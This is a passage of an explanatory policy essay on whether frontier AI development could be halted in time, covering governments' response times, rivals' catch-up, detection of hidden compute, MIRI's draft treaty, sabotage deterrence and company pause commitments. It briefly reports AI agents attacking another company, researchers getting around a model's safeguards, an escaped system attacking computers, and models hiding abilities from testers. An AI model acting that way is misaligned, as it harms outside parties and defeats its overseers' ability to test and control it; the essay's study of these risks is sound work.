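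The frontier companies' releases in 2026 came about eight weeks apart, but many were modest updates, so this pace doesn't put the world in the third row.

AI might also help people respond faster, for example by monitoring the logs of a training run or summarizing a test report overnight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such help would be useful but probably not enough, because people still have to understand the advice and institutions keep to fixed schedules. It describes the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a response to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

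Governments and companies can save more time by deciding on limits beforehand. Pachocki proposed that each company promise not to cross an agreed limit until it reaches a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan wants to use shared measures to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight. IFP recommends specifying in advance which automated research would be too dangerous, and encouraging companies that reach this point to move their staff and chips to safety work or to new uses of existing AI.

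If deciding took four of the six months in the example, a rule agreed in advance could cut the response to two months. One new model would then arrive before the stop took effect, instead of three. The mandatory wait that Amodei proposes would lengthen the gap between models. If every major model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, no more than two could follow within six months.

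A rule of this kind needs a measurement that arrives in time, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 is discouraging. The company had an early-warning threshold for automated research, apparently a doubling of the pace. In August it published a document saying that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that it had passed that point. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

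METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It released Fable 5.2 four days after the review was published.

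## Does stopping one project stop the others?

When the US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, 2026, OpenAI was two weeks from previewing GPT-5.6, and officials had to intervene with a second company. Stopping only the leading project gains time until another project reaches the same level. How much time depends on how far behind the others are and whether they keep up their pace after the leader stops.

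Suppose a rival is *L* months behind and, after the halt, works at *s* times its former pace. It reaches the leader's level after

*L* / *s*

months. A rival six months behind needs six months if nothing else changes. It needs a year if its pace halves, which could happen if it had been learning from the leader's methods and its models' answers. It needs only four months if it hires the leader's idle researchers, rents the leader's idle chips and works 1.5 times as fast. If someone steals the leader's weights, *L* is zero and the halt buys no time.

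| Who carries on | How far behind | Time a halt buys | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival company in the same country | Weeks to about five months | About the same | Release dates and test scores |
| A rival state | Usually four to eight months | About half a year | Several measurements, which partly conflict |
| A hidden project | Unknown | Possibly more than a decade, if it has few chips | One group's modeling |

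### A rival company in the same country

OpenAI and Anthropic released rival models less than three weeks apart in September 2026 and about a week apart in November. The models differ in their strengths, but if either company had stopped that autumn, the other would probably have matched its public models within weeks. Companies further behind need longer to catch up. xAI's Grok 3 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out in 2025.

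A company's lead may be larger than release dates suggest, because it can use a model before releasing it, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's rivals may also have had unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the gap between public releases.

A government can deal with a project's domestic rivals by giving them all the same order. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. On that count, a Chinese order would have to reach many more companies than an American one, and Washington would have to watch more companies to check that Beijing had enforced it.

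### A rival state

China's best models are usually four to eight months behind America's. Epoch AI calculates that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

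Some reports describe a much smaller gap. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed" and models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, the best American model led by 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that every frontier model since 2023 was American. The measures differ, and a percentage lead can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising.

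Even a single index can give two estimates of how far one model lags another. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to choose whether to compare a follower with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It also puts the average gap at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

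When one project halts, its rivals' lag in dangerous abilities matters more than their lag in general ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed many people in July 2026, and DW (2026) reported that China was just a few months behind. But a joint British and American government evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. A halt prompted by fear of AI hacking might therefore gain more time than K3's general abilities suggest.

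Six months is also the response time the previous section assumed for several governments to agree on a stop. An American halt could therefore give governments just enough time to negotiate a wider one, if talks began on the first day and met no delays. Chip controls could extend that time. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected its release interval to double if it lost all overseas computing power. If that meant Moonshot progressed at half its former pace, it would need 14 months to close a seven-month lag.

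A halt by both the United States and China would last longer, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in "a couple of years" unless the two countries can enforce the halt elsewhere.

### How could anyone find a hidden project?

A state could sign an agreement and still keep a secret laboratory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden computing power is the part most likely to fail. If developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, governments can still track each new chip from the factory, but they have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

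Satellite imagery works well for identifying large AI data centers. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that is large for the size of the building. In one test, an automated classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites look more like hospitals, hotels or offices. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to identify smaller sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using imagery as an independent check on permits and company statements, which may be incomplete.

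Electricity records are another clue, because AI chips run day and night while most businesses use less power after closing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A load that large is easy to notice but harder to attribute to AI, since smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. A site that generated its own power would not appear in grid records.

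Sales records cover more of the world's chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced, which is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

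Smuggling has already made untracked chips a large problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. These chips are evidence of weak export controls, but not necessarily of secret projects. Chinese authorities may know where many of them are, and could declare them if China joined an agreement.

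People may be easier to find than small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them in secret, because colleagues would notice them leaving. Inspectors could ask those who remained where the others had gone.

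Scher also recommends paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The payments would be modeled on those of a US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblower programs could be effective even if a developer spread its work over many small sites, where satellites and inspections would be less useful.

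Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site can be before detection fails, not how long a search takes. A calculation with invented numbers gives some idea. Suppose five independent methods, such as satellite images and interviews, each have a 1% chance of exposing a project in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds within *m* months is

1 − 0.99^(5*m*).

If all the detection methods together have a 5% chance of catching a project each month, the chance of catching it is 60% over 18 months of construction but only 14% over a three-month training run. If each method had a 5% monthly chance, the figures would be 99% and 54%. A project that has to build a large data center is therefore much easier to catch than one that already has its chips and building. An agreement signed before these data centers exist would be easier to enforce than one signed afterwards.

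### How fast could a hidden project move?

*AI 2040*, the scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence, depends on a deal with China called Plan A. The two governments would move existing chips into licensed data centers that each could audit, and would raise a shared limit on AI abilities at the same time. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. The team calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

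Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on this. If a hidden project had 1.5% of the research compute of an open one but as much labor, its software would improve at 0.015^0.45, or 15%, of the open project's speed. If it also had only 1.5% of the labor, its speed would be 1.5% of the open project's. Work that took two years in the open would take 13 to 133 years in secret. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible, provided the secret project doesn't start with a model that can already automate research or receive better methods from outside.

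However, the percentage can be misleading. If the world had 20.2 million chips, 1.5% would be about 300,000. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 300,000 H100s could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten days. A project far behind its open competitors may still be able to train a dangerous model. Alexander estimates how long it would take to win a race, which may be longer than it would take to cause a catastrophe.

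### MIRI's proposed agreement

Scher and colleagues, who all work at MIRI, published the most detailed draft of a worldwide halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition, govern it through a joint council, and press other countries to join. The agreement sets two thresholds for training compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
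| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The ceiling would prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. MIRI's is the lowest of the four proposed ceilings in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, and the other two proposals chose 10^27. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so they prefer to err on the low side. Their draft also caps post-training at 10^23 operations, which partly prevents companies from improving old models without new pre-training.

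Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, because the technology for checking chips remotely isn't ready. Countries could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent by allowing short-notice inspections that a member has no right to refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

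The next table applies the same assumptions about chip speed to clusters of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 | Would satellites find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Very likely, though concealment is possible |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Usually, if nobody conceals it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Probably not |
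| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | No, but the agreement allows it |

The agreement would require governments to find clusters hundreds of times smaller than the ones satellites reliably detect. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling within a month. But it would take eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the low ceiling leaves room for inspectors to miss some small sites.

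Better methods would reduce that margin. If they cut the required compute to a third each year, after two years the 1,000-chip cluster could match today's 10^26 run in less than 11 months. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or monitoring harder. Barnett sees a similar danger in training spread over many permitted clusters. Lowering the limit on cluster size to prevent this would make monitoring more intrusive.

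Research is harder to police than data centers. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two major models were developed on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is too little hardware to detect. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips. He lists 28 ways to enforce research limits, including resident auditors, automated review of companies' code and sting operations.

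Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier research to 1% to 10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes 2.1 years would take 21 years at 10%. He calls the guess speculative, and it assumes that people do the research. Prison wouldn't deter AI systems doing the research, and small models that run on ordinary computers would be easier to hide than people, although governments would face fewer legal objections to closely monitoring machines than to closely monitoring people.

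### Objections to the agreement

The most obvious objection is that governments won't sign. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025. They reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk of extinction, and that countries could begin with small steps such as sharing information. This doesn't show that leaders will be persuaded in time. Plan A, which asks for less, puts the chance of something like its own proposal happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

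Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, argue against waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and a finished one is much harder to control. They also argue that large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments will have more reason to build them as they grow more interested in AI. The calculation about detection also supports acting early, since a site is easiest to detect during construction.

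Some critics fear that chip tracking, research bans and interviews with scientists would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping the powers narrow and sharing control among countries. They think the present course is worse, because a company that succeeds in building superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison persuades only people who expect superintelligence soon, because everyone else would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

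Others say the plan is too weak because it leaves the chips in place. A country that quit could start a forbidden training run almost at once, whereas destroying chips and factories might force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they trust monitoring and a firm response to stop a country that quits. Leaving the chips in place is a real weakness, because although monitoring would reveal the breach immediately, other governments might have only days or weeks to act.

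The drafts also disagree about how long a halt should last. MIRI wants one that could continue for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Alexander doubts that a deal would last that long. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A therefore lets AI advance under supervision, so that the parties gain something before the deal collapses. Scher and colleagues consider this too dangerous while nobody can control the resulting systems, and both objections could be correct.

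### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different approach, in which the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking overwhelming power through AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state about to gain such power would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would sabotage its project. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers. In their view, no state would try if it knew this would happen. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

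The threat of attack could restrain rival states without a treaty or inspectors. It relies on the size of frontier data centers, which makes them hard to hide and easy to damage. The threat might also encourage states to accept inspections, since a government that can prove it isn't building superintelligence has less reason to fear an attack.

Critics object that deterrence needs a visible trigger that both sides agree on. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project moves gradually from helping programmers to running its own research, and much of this happens inside a company before any release. Even METR, which had seen Anthropic's private figures, could say only that the company's models had plausibly passed its threshold for faster research. A foreign spy agency would have to make a similar judgment from incomplete, stolen information. It could start a war over an ordinary product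 by acting too early, or wait so long that copies of the model might already be elsewhere.

An attack on a data center may also delay a developer only briefly. If the developer kept its staff and saved copies of its models, and rebuilt as fast as xAI built Colossus, it might resume within months. Repeated attacks could delay it longer.

A written agreement could set the clear threshold that deterrence lacks. Under MIRI's draft, a training run above 10^24 operations or an undeclared cluster of more than 16 chips would be a breach. Members would first try to settle the dispute, then impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Such a threat is easier to believe when everyone knows what triggers it. Governments would still have to detect the breach, and a nuclear-armed state might doubt that anyone would attack it over a training run.

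### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had announced no limits on developing it. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. In its account of the talks, China called for AI to remain under human control.

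Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. The promise covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could keep it while training a far more powerful model.

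The incident channel could be useful sooner. If an escaped AI system attacked Chinese computers from an American data center, a quick call might keep Beijing from mistaking it for an American attack. The channel also resembles the transparency and confidence-building measures that begin MIRI's staged plan, long before anyone stops a training run. The later stages require each country to count its chips and admit the other's inspectors, and nothing made public after the two summits commits either government to that. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. That may lengthen America's lead, but it also gives Chinese developers a reason to look for computing power that Washington can't monitor.

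## Would anyone see the danger in time and choose to stop?

Somebody has to decide when to use an inspection, a court order or a treaty. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI owned the machines its agents were running on and had good reason to stop them from attacking another company, but it took OpenAI 55 days to understand what they were doing. Other people recognize a danger and carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed in the job despite also saying that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend.

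### What can anyone know about a model in advance?

A model's average error at predicting text usually falls fairly steadily as training runs get larger, but that average doesn't show which new skills the model will gain. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett warn that abilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably as models grow.

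A small improvement at each step can take a model surprisingly quickly from almost always failing a long task to usually completing it. Suppose a dangerous task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%.

Testers who had scored the steps separately would have seen this coming. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that some researchers doubt abilities really appear suddenly. But testers can score steps separately only for dangers they have already thought of.

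Tests of a finished model can miss dangers too. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, while a million runs by customers would produce about 100 cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that better supporting software can make a released model more dangerous without changing its weights, and that a model might hide its abilities from testers.

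The public also depends on companies to report what they find. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

Barnett concludes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before governments lose track of too many, how to predict a model's abilities before a company trains it, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

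| Could governments reverse it? | Developments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spreading beyond governments' ability to track them; society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections |

Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. His argument is strongest for the first row, where a late response may achieve nothing, and weaker for the last, where governments could recover from a delay. But the same reasoning would have supported a halt years ago, because nobody can show that it is too early to stop if nobody can see the point of no return. According to Ball, Amodei thinks a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent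 agents. He compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria.

### Did the warnings of 2026 change policy?

People who expect gradual progress reply to Barnett that if each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, small accidents should come before large ones, and society can tighten its rules after each accident. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices this way, but doubt that AI can do the same, because some of its possible harms are irreversible. The events of 2026 are a partial test of the gradualist argument.

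| Warning | What companies did | What the US government did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards (June) | Anthropic added a filter | Imposed export controls on two models for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 shows similar abilities (June) | OpenAI limited the launch for about two weeks | Asked for the limits, without a legal order |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and tests | Had passed no law limiting training by early December |

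Warnings came before any catastrophe, and some people responded well to them. Fortune (2026) reports that officials delayed GPT-5.6 after determining that its abilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Ball writes that the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress.

Legislation moved much more slowly. Four and a half months after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it and Anthropic had released six main models between them, and none of the bills in Congress had become law. This gives little support to the idea that society will tighten the rules after each accident. Congress might have acted faster after a more harmful accident, but that would have meant waiting for a disaster to serve as the warning.

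A frightened government can also do the wrong thing. IFP worries that a backlash against AI could produce badly designed measures, such as a general ban on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also deprive people of computing power for solving other problems.

### What have companies promised?

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how the company will find and limit catastrophic risks. These typically include some commitment to pause. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

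| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practice of every company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or could veto it. An outsider can't tell whether a company has broken a promise worded this way. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards could give the others an excuse to lower theirs.

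The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI halted some work after the July attack, even though the industry's written promises were vague. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the last row of the table suggests that companies could easily do better on governance by copying what others already do.

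California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. It isn't clear what counts as a violation, and the law may encourage companies to make vague commitments, since a promise to consider something is hard to break.

Amodei has made a simpler promise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The promise may well be sincere, but it leaves the judgment entirely to Anthropic.

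Alaga and Schuett tried in 2023 to replace such private judgments with a shared rule. Their scheme, coordinated pausing, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
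5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor, or law. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities.

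Competition law is a serious obstacle because rivals that agree to hold back products may be breaking it. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party, such as a shared auditor, could avoid some of this problem by passing warnings between the companies.

Something like step 3 happened informally in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records and pause some work. Nobody had agreed on a threshold for resuming, so each company decided for itself when to restart.

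### Why doesn't one company stop first?

A company that stops alone bears the cost and loses customers to its rivals, who share the benefit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, though both would prefer both stopping to both carrying on.

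Financial commitments add to the pressure not to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements last for years, so a company in that position may have to keep paying for chips during a pause.

A company that stops alone cannot remove the danger from its competitors, but it can still reduce the total risk. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If one company stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%, unless the other three hire its idle staff and move faster.

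In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't ask for a pause. The signatories, who numbered over 1,300 by August, include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic.

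The statement has led mainly to discussion and proposals. Altman said he had talked with the White House about the need to slow down. IFP responded with 23 recommendations. One is to give CAISI, the government's testing center, a budget of at least $84 million a year. Another is to build a data center to show that outsiders can verify its work. IFP also pointed out that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

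The company heads spoke up in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki had just written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. A letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the labs to negotiate a joint framework for how fast they proceed, with independent verification, because government would probably act too slowly.

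On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

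Three days later, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported less urgency in Washington. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits again on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's plan would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the VandeHei and Allen column.

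Anthropic has also accepted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for its AI research, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants to make law. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These figures are rough, since the group's forecasting model had recently failed to predict how fast Anthropic would speed up. Still, both delays are far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

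Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks even that would be too little. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause unwise because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

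They disagree largely about how much time safety requires. If US developers slowed down for a year and Chinese developers did not, the United States would lose its lead over China, which averages seven months.

### Who could say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an off switch is little use unless an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to use it. They want anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to explain publicly who inside the organization can stop a system, who outside can check that decision, and what happens if AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They say each answer should include a name, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, though they would accept an admission that nobody has tested one.

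**Each decision would have a named owner.** Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The record would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which incidents to class as minor. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not need to stop. Under this system, the company would have had to record who decided to let it run.

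A named owner might also save time. In the invented virus case, the decision took 30 of the 41 days. If one person had the authority to decide and a week to do it, the response would take 18 days. A company that releases its model 60 days after post-training starts could then respond before release if the first warning came by day 42, instead of day 19.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could inspect and warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to have an independent team that could also block it from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside an isolated test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund for these teams, and no chief executive could dismiss the person who holds this power. This would create a checkpoint before training,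 which binding AI laws currently lack.

People with the power to stop a project may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years, but never used its strongest measure. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

For each new generation of models, the company would publish two clocks. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time to check is how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Checking is allowed to take longer than building, because the clocks are meant to reveal "review debt", which grows when a company moves on to the next model before it has dealt with serious questions about the last. Each company would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

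A company that finished a major model every eight weeks would produce six or seven a year. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report about 113 days after its cutoff date. If each check took that long, one team could check only three models a year. Two teams could check nearly all of them, but each review would still arrive after the company had finished two more models. Extra reviewers therefore can't replace a rule that the company must wait for the review before taking the next step.

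Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to begin by publishing this information, which any of them could do alone. Contracts would later give the supervisor real power, and laws would make the arrangement last. Publication alone stops nothing, and the figures would mainly give employees, investors and officials something specific to ask about. Until there is a supervisor, the company runs both clocks and can choose when they start.

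### What would a mistaken stop cost?

If people stop more readily, they will also stop more often when there is no danger. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are truly dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so almost three-quarters of the alarms would be false. If stopping a dangerous model always prevented the disaster, stopping at every alarm would still be worthwhile as long as a disaster did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a stop (67 stops divided by 18 disasters). A pandemic would easily meet that condition, but a wave of minor fraud might not.

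People who have seen many false alarms may also ignore a real one. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold for pausing because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models get through. They don't specify the right level. The order against Fable 5 was probably a false alarm, but it did little lasting damage, so a short, reversible mistake seems bearable.

A long halt would do more harm. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, many people could die because of a delay of even a few months. He runs a company that sells AI, but he also argues for a slower pace, so this isn't simply a sales pitch. A narrow halt would do less harm because people could keep using existing models, including for medical research.

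Stopping AI could also put too much power in the government's hands. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, officials would need to license models and restrict those with public weights, and would then ask for more controls as AI improved. They point to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software and require a way for officials to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

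IFP also sees a danger of power concentrating in AI companies. A company whose internal models pulled far ahead of the public ones could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. People who fear concentrated power therefore have reason to limit both the government's authority to stop AI and the companies' freedom to continue developing it in private.

A pause could also end badly if governments stopped only large training runs, because chips would still accumulate and researchers would still find better methods. Suppose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold. The first large run after a one-year pause could be equivalent to one with 7.5 times the compute of the last run before the pause. After two years, the jump would be 56-fold. Without a pause, developers would make the 7.5-fold increase in six or seven steps of about 1.4-fold each,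 at the 2026 release pace, and could study the models along the way.

This is a good argument against a pause that covers only training and ends all at once. Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production and research too, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages. The jump would also be smaller if researchers need large runs to discover better methods, as some evidence on algorithmic progress suggests.

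### Would resilience work better?

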